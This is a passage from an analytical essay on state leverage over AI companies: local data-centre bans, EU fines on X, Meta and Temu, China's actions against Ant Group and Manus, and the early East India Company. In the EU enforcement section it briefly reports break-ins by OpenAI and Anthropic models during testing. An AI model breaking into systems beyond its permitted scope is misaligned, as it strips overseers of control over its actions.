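Many American towns have decided it is better to refuse a data centre at the start. On 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and the industry lost all but one, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts, a small fraction of what a frontier developer needs. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

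Some of the votes in Illinois were only advisory, and a state legislature can usually overrule its towns. But states may be turning against data centres too, which would make a town's refusal much more effective. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas's tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, and that voters there elected a governor who had called for a temporary ban on new data centres.

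Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,300 people in Michigan, did not have that support. In September 2025 its board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data centre that the developer Related Digital planned for OpenAI and Oracle. Within days the developer and the landowners sued. They argued that the township had unlawfully excluded data centres, because Michigan law forbids a community to ban a type of land use entirely if there is a demonstrated need for it. The township faced an expensive case that it might lose, and settled in October.

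The project went ahead. The township got limits on noise and water use, protection for some of the farmland, and about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects. That was 0.2% of the $7 billion announced for the site. In December Michigan's utility commission approved contracts to supply the site with 1.4 gigawatts, without holding the full hearing that opponents wanted.

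The Ohio towns with outright bans could face similar lawsuits if their state's courts take Michigan's approach. A limit on size is probably easier to defend, because it still allows some data centres.

### What construction changes

A host loses little by refusing a data centre before construction. It gives up promised taxes and jobs, but nobody depends on them yet. The developer doesn't lose much either if another county will take the project. Refusal can therefore keep a data centre out, but it is a weak way to change how an AI company behaves. It works better where the site is hard to replace, for example because it has a spare high-voltage line.

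Under Vernon's obsolescing bargain, the host should have the advantage once the data centre is running, because the company has sunk its investment and would lose more from a shutdown. In Southaven, xAI did accept a schedule for retiring turbines, and by October it had removed nearly a dozen. But Mississippi's own losses from a shutdown had also grown, which made the state less willing to impose one, and it never threatened to.

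An EPA plan could weaken regulators further. In September 2025 the agency announced that it would let developers build the non-polluting parts of a plant before they have an air permit. By the time an official considered the turbines, the building would be nearly finished, with workers on site but no power supply.

The division of authority matters as much as the timing. Neighbours suffer the noise and pollution, while the town collects property taxes, the state gains jobs and the federal government uses the model. A higher level of government can often overrule a lower one, as Michigan's law did in Saline, but it may also need the lower one's help. To cut off xAI's electricity over an unsafe model, federal officials would have to persuade a Mississippi regulator that has spent a year defending the company's turbines.

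Communities can also give up leverage in exchange for benefits. In August 2025 the Memphis city council voted to spend a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI on the neighbourhoods nearest its sites. The money compensates the people who live with the pollution, but also gives them a reason to want the data centre to stay open. None of the terms that Memphis, Southaven or Saline obtained concerned how the companies train or test their models. Local officials wanted money, quiet and cleaner air, and had no reason to use their influence on AI safety.

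### Ways round the grid and the town

Developers are trying several ways to reduce the number of local approvals they need. The most common is generating power from gas on site, which replaces a wait for utility power with a wait for turbines, because manufacturers have already sold years of future production. A permanent plant still needs an air permit from the state or county, and often land-use approval and a new pipeline. xAI's experience suggests that a friendly regulator can make the air permit easy to get, but that a lawsuit can leave the plant's legal position uncertain for years.

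Nuclear contracts leave the developer more dependent on federal regulators. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years, but Constellation, which owns the reactor, needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval to restart it. Connecting a data centre directly to an existing reactor can also require permission. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected changes that would have let an Amazon data centre take more power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, also in Pennsylvania. The next year, Amazon and the plant's owner redesigned their deal to send the electricity through the public grid.

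Building on federal land takes much of the decision away from local governments. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. A developer there needs a lease from the department and a federal environmental review, and its generators normally still need air permits under state rules. If a developer moved to such a site, the federal government would gain bargaining power at the county's expense, because it would be both landlord and regulator. It could, for example, write AI safety conditions into the lease.

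The most ambitious plan is to put data centres in orbit, where they could run on sunlight. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to authorise up to a million satellites for such data centres. The experiments so far are tiny by comparison. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025, and Google plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027. A company needs a licence from the FCC for its satellites' radio frequencies and another from the Federal Aviation Administration for its rockets. An orbital data centre would be outside the control of the town council, the utility and the state air regulator, but either federal agency could block it by refusing a licence.

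## The European Union's enforcement against American AI firms

Most governments don't control a building site, power line or export licence that a frontier developer needs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Other governments can still decide what companies may sell to their people. The European Union has about 450 million residents and detailed laws on AI and online platforms, so it is the strongest test of whether market access gives governments leverage over firms they don't host.

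Europe has ASML's chip-making machines, but ASML sells them to manufacturers such as TSMC, not to AI developers. The Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, could not restrict them to pressure one developer without hurting the others.

### Powers over platforms and models

The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces two relevant laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for violations. The AI Act includes rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), these rules apply to any company that offers such a model in Europe, wherever it is based.

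Developers had to follow the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the escalating powers of the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model with access to the source code, and then require the developer to reduce a risk. In the extreme case, it can make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. For refusing to provide information or access, the maximum is 1% or €7.5 million.

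An amending law has since delayed another part of the AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 because the technical standards might not be ready. The rules will now apply in 2027 and 2028, according to OPI, the Greek copyright office. The August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

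The AI Office has used its new powers cautiously. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes talks with developers as the "first tool of choice" and says that in this respect "nothing changes in August". The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

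The summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models led to the first serious test of the EU's enforcement. The EU AI Office asked the two companies for more information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Formal investigations could begin in December or January, but the AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

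The main cases against American companies stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Company and issue | Law | Formal start | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data | DSA | December 2023 | €120 million fine in December 2025; Commission accepts X's corrective plan in July 2026 |
| Meta: scam advertisements | DSA | April 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach, 3 December 2026 |
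| X: sexual images made with Grok | DSA | January 2026 | No decision yet |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: break-ins during tests | AI Act | None yet | Commission is assessing the companies' replies |

The Commission has not fined anyone or made a developer withdraw a model under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The best evidence on whether the Commission's fines work comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA).

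### What the fine on X changed

The €120 million fine on X was the first under the DSA. The Commission objected that X misled users about which accounts were verified by selling blue checkmarks, kept inadequate records of its advertising, and denied researchers access to public data. It set the amount according to the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches (Bellissens 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The fine was probably about 5% of X's annual revenue, but X belongs to the same group as xAI and SpaceX, and the group could easily afford it.

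X challenged the decision in court. It could have given a financial guarantee instead of paying during the case, but by March 2026 it had paid the fine, according to TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026). It also offered to change the checkmarks in Europe. In July the Commission accepted a further plan in which X promised a better advertising archive and free access to public data for eligible researchers. The Commission's advisory board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

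X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, more than three years after the case began. So far the Commission has obtained money and promises, and only the audit will show whether X has kept those promises. The changes also cost X little compared with redesigning a frontier model or delaying its release. X is less likely to treat the fine as a running cost than its size suggests, because the DSA also lets the Commission impose daily penalties on a platform that fails to correct a breach.

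A €200 million fine similarly led Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, to agree to changes. In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to improve its risk analysis and examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). Without a fine, Meta appears to have done less. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission alleges that the risk from scam advertisements remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports. Meta can still contest that finding.

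The Grok case involved much more serious harm. Around the start of 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, and it produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). X added safeguards after an international outcry, long before the Commission could have finished an investigation. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. Publicity and the prospect of action by several governments probably changed X's conduct faster than the DSA's formal procedure did, although the new inquiry was part of that pressure.

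### What each side would lose

The largest penalty the Union can impose is exclusion from its market. The accounts of older technology companies give a rough guide to how much revenue an American AI firm would lose. Meta earned about 23% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, and Alphabet earned 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Both regions include countries outside the Union, so a fifth of revenue is a reasonable guess for the Union alone, though the share may differ for OpenAI and Anthropic.

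On that guess, the maximum AI Act fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about eight weeks of European sales, so a company would rather pay it than leave. The company might also prefer the fine to obeying an expensive rule. If a safety requirement delayed new models and cost a developer 5% of its annual revenue (c), the developer would lose less by breaking the rule, even if it were certain to be fined 3% (F), unless the Commission could impose the fine repeatedly. An order to withdraw the model could raise the loss towards 20% and make complying the better choice.

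The actual loss would be smaller if the developer could sell elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of AI chips and memory. A developer without enough computing power to serve all its customers could leave Europe and use the freed capacity for buyers in America or Asia. It would still lose established customers and give its rivals an opening, but its net loss could be well below a fifth of revenue.

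Product delays suggest that companies want access to the European market but can sometimes wait for it. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU in 2024, citing the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms. That year Meta also paused the European launch of its AI assistant after Irish regulators objected to its plans to train on users' posts. Both products launched in the EU in spring 2025, though Meta's assistant had fewer features than in the United States. The delays put pressure on regulators by making Europeans wait, but they also gave the companies time to comply, so the delays are weak evidence that a firm would leave permanently.

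Europe would lose little if one developer withdrew one model, because customers could switch to a competitor, but losing several American suppliers at once would be much worse. Federal Reserve economists put the Union's share of high-end AI computing power at about 5% in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market that year, according to Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm. Even Mistral, a French developer, relies on American chip designs.

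The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how little control Europe has over its supply of AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Anthropic's older models stayed online, but European governments had no say in the withdrawal. If the Commission ordered a model withdrawn, European users would similarly lose access, although the order could give them notice and time to switch.

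Models with downloadable weights offer some protection, since no foreign government can switch off a copy already running on European computers. In July 2026, however, they were not a full substitute for the strongest closed models. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Using Kimi K3 would also replace some reliance on the United States with reliance on a Chinese developer for the next version.

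### Pressure from Washington

A company can keep operating after it is fined, so the Commission loses little service by fining it. In the earlier model, S would be low and the threat of a fine easy to believe. The American government can raise S by retaliating. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The chip threat was particularly serious for Europe, which depends on those chips to build its own AI.

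The Commission fined X four months later. Within weeks, the American trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral among others. In the same period, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship. One was Breton, the former commissioner who had publicly reminded Musk that Twitter must follow European rules.

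The US Justice Department also applied to the Union's General Court in September 2026 to support X's case against the fine, as Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. They noted that this was the department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months, after it supported xAI over the Mississippi turbines. The Commission replied that the Union has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens.

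Tariffs could cost Europe far more than it collects in fines. The Union exported roughly €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. Raising tariffs on those goods by one percentage point would add about €5 billion a year, more than forty times the fine on X, although American importers would bear part of it. A threat of retaliation can also divide European governments, because carmakers and other exporters would bear the cost of a dispute about AI.

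It is hard to tell how much this pressure has weakened enforcement. The Commission has continued to act, opening the Grok inquiry about a month after the visa bans and issuing its preliminary finding against Meta in December 2026. The Grok inquiry has lasted more than ten months without a decision, but the first X case took two years, and the Meta case took more than two and a half to reach a preliminary finding. These delays could come from fear of Washington or from the Commission's usual pace. The size of the X fine is also hard to interpret, because nobody outside the Commission knows what it would have charged without American threats.

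American support for X also shows that a firm's need for its host government can make the firm stronger abroad, because that government has reasons to protect it. The claim that firms need states leaves this out. The protection may be uneven, since Musk's companies have received it twice while the administration has spent much of 2026 in court against Anthropic. If the Commission investigates both OpenAI and Anthropic, Washington's response will show whether it defends American AI developers in general or only those it favors.

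### States with smaller markets

A small country has less revenue to withhold from an AI developer than the European Union does. Suppose a developer earns 20% of its revenue in the Union and 0.2% in a country of a few million people, and obeying a new safety rule in either place would cost it 1% of its revenue. If it expects to lose the market by disobeying, it should obey the Union, but it would save money by leaving the small country. The small country's threat to exclude the developer would therefore fail even if the developer believed it. The developer is more likely to obey the small country's rule if doing so costs little, for instance because it only has to block one feature for local users.

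Small and medium-sized states have won changes of this kind. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service within a month, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to training on personal data. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 over the sexual images and lifted their bans within about three weeks, after X took or promised further measures. Britain was also investigating, so neither country was acting alone.

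These countries got results much faster than the Commission's formal cases have, perhaps because a block takes effect at once and X had to satisfy several governments anyway. They also asked for limited changes, and none tried to make a developer delay a frontier model everywhere or train it differently. Blocking one chatbot does a country little harm when others are available, but a country whose banks and hospitals relied on its underlying model would have more reason to hesitate.

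A small state can also copy the Union's rules. A developer that has already paid to test and document a model for the AI Act can give the same information to another government at little extra cost. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European standards through global companies the "Brussels effect". It is strongest when a company finds it cheaper to sell one version everywhere, and weaker when the company can easily offer Europeans a different service, as X did with its checkmarks.

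Governments can also join with states that have more to offer. *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) argues that governments are forming "techno-blocs", selective alliances with firms and other governments, because even powerful states lack some of the chips, energy, talent and capital that AI requires. Members exchange inputs and easier access to their markets for advanced technology, so a small country with cheap electricity or money to invest has something to trade. But Weymouth notes that the blocs reinforce the leading firms' dominance, and a country that joins to obtain a model may be reluctant to risk losing it over a safety rule.

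Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, keep open-weight alternatives and pool their resources regionally. They think only a handful of states could train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Their recommendations would reduce what a customer state loses in a dispute, making its threats more credible, but would add little to what the firm loses.

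The argument that AI firms need states is therefore much weaker outside the host countries. A customer state can withhold from a frontier developer almost none of the inputs the argument usually lists, and protection from its courts and police matters mainly to the company's local business. The European Union has a large enough market to win modest changes, and perhaps expensive ones if it is willing to exclude a model. A country with a small market can keep a dangerous product away from its own people, but it can seldom change how the company builds it for everyone else.

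## China's treatment of Ant Group and its AI firms

China's technology companies are based in the country, so the government can act directly against the people who own and run them. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and seldom stop it. The European Union, by contrast, can fine an American developer or exclude it from the European market, but the firm's owners and engineers live elsewhere. The best-known example of China using this power came before the AI boom, in 2020, when the government acted against Ant Group, a financial company that Jack Ma had built out of his online retailer, Alibaba.

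### The cancelled share sale

Ant ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users, and arranged loans through it. Banks supplied nearly all the money, and only about 2% of the consumer loans stayed on Ant's books. Ant planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, in the largest share sale in history. *China's markets welcome homegrown tech* (McGregor, 2020) put Ant's expected value at roughly $310 billion, more than that of any of China's four big state-owned banks.

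On 24 October Ma told a conference of bankers and regulators in Shanghai that finance suffered from "outdated supervision", as Elegant and Chandler (2020) reported in *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech*. Nine days later regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives, and published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai Stock Exchange halted the $35 billion share sale. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* cited the summons and a changed regulatory environment, and concluded that Ant "may no longer meet the conditions" for listing.

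Regulators had a serious reason to worry about Ant, because a company that earns fees on loans but leaves the losses to banks has an incentive to lend too much. If the 30% rule had applied to all of Ant's consumer loans, about 1.7 trillion yuan, Ant would have had to hold more than 500 billion yuan of them on its own books, up from roughly 35 billion. *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group* (Chen and Frost, 2020) reported that officials had warned Ant to expect the same capital restrictions as banks.

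The timing suggests a political motive as well. All the main government departments had approved the sale in less than a month, according to Forkast, and they already knew then how Ant lent. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that President Xi Jinping had personally stopped the sale, allegedly out of anger at the speech (Hu (2020), in *Jack Ma Pays Price*). Officials were probably concerned about Ant before the speech, since they can hardly have written the lending rules in nine days. But the speech better explains why they acted at the last minute instead of before approving the sale.

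In April 2021 China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. Two days later Ant agreed to turn itself into a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, reducing his share of the votes from just over 50% to about 6%. Regulators ended the case that July by fining Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan, about $1 billion. Ant then offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, three-quarters less than in 2020.

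### Property as something the state supplies

Almost everything Ma lost was a legal right. A founder's shares are valuable because the law requires the company to count the founder's votes and everyone else to respect the founder's ownership. A stock market listing is permission to sell shares to the public. A firm keeps control of its software and customer data only if officials are willing to stop others from taking them and don't take them themselves. Firms rarely count these rights as a service from the state, because in most rich countries few people expect the state to withdraw them.

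Alibaba's foreign shareholders had an especially fragile claim on the company. China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so they owned shares in a Cayman Islands company with contracts entitling it to the profits of the Chinese businesses. Beijing had tolerated such arrangements for two decades without clearly endorsing them, and investors who bought Alibaba shares in New York were relying on it to continue doing so.

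A government can punish a firm's owner by taking property without interrupting the firm's service, which makes property convenient to threaten. When Ma lost voting control of Ant, Alipay's users could still make payments. In the earlier model, the owner's loss (F) was enormous and the state's immediate loss (S) was small, so the threat was credible. An American president who tried the same thing would soon face a court challenge, as Trump did over the boycott of Anthropic.

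Owners who can keep their property only as long as the state allows it also tend to give more than the law requires. In September 2021, after Xi had called for "common prosperity", Alibaba pledged 100 billion yuan to the cause over five years, though no law required it to. The pledge was more than five times the size of its fine.

The state also has trouble convincing founders that it will stop intervening. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in the 1990s that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it. Founders who come after Ma could obey every rule and still not know whether the next change of policy would threaten their shares. They therefore have reason to invest less, keep their companies small, or move abroad before anyone notices them.

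### What the crackdown cost China

Single-day falls in share prices give the cleanest estimate of the damage. Alibaba owned a third of Ant, and its American-listed shares fell by 8% on the day the exchange stopped the sale. They fell by another 13% on 24 December 2020, when regulators announced the competition case. The two falls cost shareholders around $160 billion, more than fifty times the eventual fine. Many shareholders were foreigners, so most of the loss did not fall on the Chinese state.

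The longer decline is harder to attribute. By October 2022 Alibaba had lost about 80% of its peak value. Over the same period, Beijing banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi, but technology shares also fell for other reasons. American regulators were threatening to delist Chinese companies. Rising interest rates pulled down technology stocks everywhere, and the Nasdaq index fell by a third in 2022. Alibaba was also losing customers to a cheaper rival, Pinduoduo.

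Private investment also slowed after Beijing's treatment of Ma. By official figures, it grew by 7% in 2021 and 0.9% in 2022, then shrank by 0.4% in 2023. Most of the slowdown came from housing, where Beijing had limited developers' borrowing in 2020 and several of the largest developers then defaulted. Excluding property development, private investment grew by 9.2% in 2023. Covid-19 lockdowns also depressed spending in 2022. The crackdown did not cause the national slump, though it may have discouraged founders and venture capitalists in ways that don't show up in these totals.

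The government nevertheless acted as though it needed the firms. In December 2022 it promised to support internet platforms in creating jobs and competing abroad. Urban unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds reached 21.3% in June 2023. On 17 February 2025 Xi met business leaders in Beijing (photograph in Free Malaysia Today, *China tells AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, 2025). The guests included Jack Ma, Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI developer DeepSeek, and Tencent's Pony Ma (photograph in The Korea Times, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, 2025). A law promising private firms equal treatment and protection of their property took effect in May 2025.

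Beijing had given back very little by then. Ma did not recover control of Ant, which remained under the central bank's supervision. The government eased off after it had won, so its need for growth seems to have limited new crackdowns without changing the outcome for Ant.

### Travel limits on AI staff

Eleven days after Xi's meeting, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials feared that the entrepreneurs and researchers might reveal confidential information or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips. Officials in technology centres such as Beijing and Shanghai had issued warnings, but there was no formal ban at that stage (GZERO Media, 2025).

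The warnings became controls in 2026. DeepSeek's researchers were the first who had to hand their passports to their employer, and the practice then spread to other private companies (The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*). Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that people doing advanced AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Beijing had long restricted travel by executives of state companies and some academics, but Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, thought extending the restrictions to the private sector was new. By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. The requirement was not a blanket ban, and outsiders did not know whether it applied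 to every restricted employee's family, according to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

State Council Order 841, in force since 15 September 2026, lets the Commerce Ministry and other central authorities stop a citizen from leaving China if that person has broken rules on exporting technology and may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that officials may not bar someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. Officials must also give written notice of the facts, the legal basis and the available remedies, except in cases involving national security or a criminal investigation.

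The controls that Bloomberg described go further than the order, applying to people because of the work they do and to relatives who have broken no rule. The national security exception could remove the right to notice in exactly the cases that involve AI. An employer can also keep a researcher in China by holding their passport, which leaves the researcher no official decision to appeal. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the grounds for a ban "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

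The state can withhold an engineer's passport, like Jack Ma's shares, without losing the firm's services, because the engineer keeps working. The harm comes later, when talented people decide where to build their careers. Bloomberg expected ambitious specialists to have to choose early between staying in China and leaving, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). Nusca reported that Damien Ma, who directs the Carnegie Endowment's China centre, said "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

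### Meta's purchase of Manus

The founders of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports, had tried to leave China early. Their start-up, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By the end of the year it reported $100 million in annual recurring revenue, and in December Meta bought it for $2 billion.

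China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, opened a security review of Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes the agency's concerns as data transfers and foreign ownership of services operating in China. In March the authorities barred Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country (The Next Web, *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*, 2026). On 27 April the agency issued a one-line order to "prohibit foreign investment in Manus in accordance with laws and regulations" and to undo the purchase (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). The deal had closed four months earlier, and the law firm O'Melveny (2026) noted that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations.

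Meta complied anyway. In June Manus's early investors, including Tencent, were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the sale. By September it was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

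Beijing thus reversed the completed sale of a Singaporean company to an American one. Moving the company had put its shares under another country's law, but its founders were still Chinese citizens and were in China when Beijing acted. Meta also had a reason to give way, because it earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China, nine times what it paid for Manus, even though its social networks are blocked there.

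Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the order would have a chilling effect on the country's AI sector. A company that cannot be sold to a foreign buyer is worth less to its founder and investors. Beijing has since tightened the rules on taking money and technology abroad, which now cover individual residents as well as firms, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment*. Manus cannot be the whole reason. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* reports that officials spent more than a year drafting those regulations, so they had started before Meta's purchase.

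### Chips and model exports

Beijing also tells AI firms which chips to buy. The internet regulator discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 in the summer of 2025, and that September it told the largest technology companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip designed for China, the *Financial Times* reported. In November Reuters reported that new data centres receiving state money could use only Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.

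These instructions were expensive for the developers, because Chinese chips were slower and used more electricity for the same work. In the clearest case, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, but according to the *Financial Times* the training kept failing and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. After ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent complained about the cost, local governments offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres running on Chinese chips. Beijing also let ByteDance and Tencent import some Nvidia H200s in August 2026. The state had enough power over these firms to ignore their complaints, but it compensated them and made exceptions because it also wanted them to keep up with American developers.

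Beijing has shown the same restraint over model exports. In October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. Days later an account affiliated with state television announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad. The proposal does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Washington's order against Anthropic in June had treated that kind of use as an export. The Chinese proposal is milder on this point, probably because Beijing wants its models to win foreign users.

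### What Beijing uses its power for

The Chinese cases are strong evidence that a host state can subdue its largest firms if it controls their owners' property and their employees' movements. They also count against the simplest version of the worry about AI, that a government won't dare to restrict a firm it relies on. DeepSeek's models are built into hundreds of Chinese products and government services, and Singh and Reuel report that they are used in surveillance and are being explored for military uses. Beijing still restricted DeepSeek's staff, partly because it relied on the company.

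The Chinese government has made much less use of this power to enforce general rules. Officials punished Ant partly over risky lending but timed the punishment to follow a speech, and the controls on AI staff, Manus and chips all serve the rivalry with the United States. The main rule for all public chatbots is political. Regulations from 2023 require a model's answers to reflect "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's models avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the persecution of Uyghurs. DeepSeek complies, but censoring answers is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than delaying its best model.

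A safety rule that slowed China's leading developers would be a harder test, because the slowdown would hurt the state too. Beijing could certainly make DeepSeek stop training a dangerous model, but it might not want to while it believes that American firms are ahead, and no court or opposition party could press it to. China's internet regulator is examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA, citing Gizmodo. That inquiry, which began in 2026, is closer to ordinary regulation.

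## Parliament and the East India Company, 1767 to 1858

None of the disputes described so far has lasted more than a few years, which is too short to show whether a state keeps its leverage while a firm grows more powerful. Parliament bargained with the English East India Company for much longer, from 1767, a decade after the Company conquered Bengal in 1757, until 1858. The Company had its own army, courts, coinage and taxpayers, so it came closer to being a state than any technology firm has. But its directors and most of its owners lived in Britain, under British law.

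Historians disagree about when the East India Company became a political power. Bowen's *The Business of Empire* describes a steady trading business with few territorial ambitions until war with France reached India in the 1740s. Stern's *The Company-State* argues that the Company was governing long before that, by collecting taxes, waging war and planting colonies. On either account, the scale of its power changed in 1765, when the Mughal emperor granted it the diwani, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Contemporaries expected this to bring in £2 million to £4 million a year.

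### What each side supplied

The Company's main asset in Britain was its monopoly. Royal charters, and later Acts of Parliament, barred other British merchants from trading east of the Cape of Good Hope. The charters also let the Company make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, coin money and run courts. In 1754 Parliament gave the Company's officers clearer legal powers to try mutineers and deserters.

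The Company also needed the Royal Navy. Peers (2012), in a review of Stern's book, explains that fighting pirates, unlicensed traders and European rivals quickly exhausted the Company's own resources, and that it gave up some autonomy when it turned to the Admiralty for help. After the ruler of Bengal captured Calcutta in 1756, a royal squadron helped the Company's commander, Robert Clive, retake it, and within months he had conquered Bengal.

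In return, the Company had lent the state £4.2 million by 1744, mostly to keep its monopoly. Parliament generally had to repay this debt before it could end the monopoly. The Company also supplied saltpetre for gunpowder. Customs duties on its goods were worth even more, and the duty on tea alone raised over £3 million a year in the last years of the monopoly.

Ministers had once tried to find an alternative to the Company. In 1698 the Company offered the government £700,000 for a secure monopoly, but rival merchants offered £2 million and were allowed to form their own company. The old Company bought £315,000 of the new one's stock and went on trading, and the two completed a merger in 1709. Encouraging competition had raised the price the state could get for the monopoly, but it again had only one company to deal with.

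### The £400,000 payment

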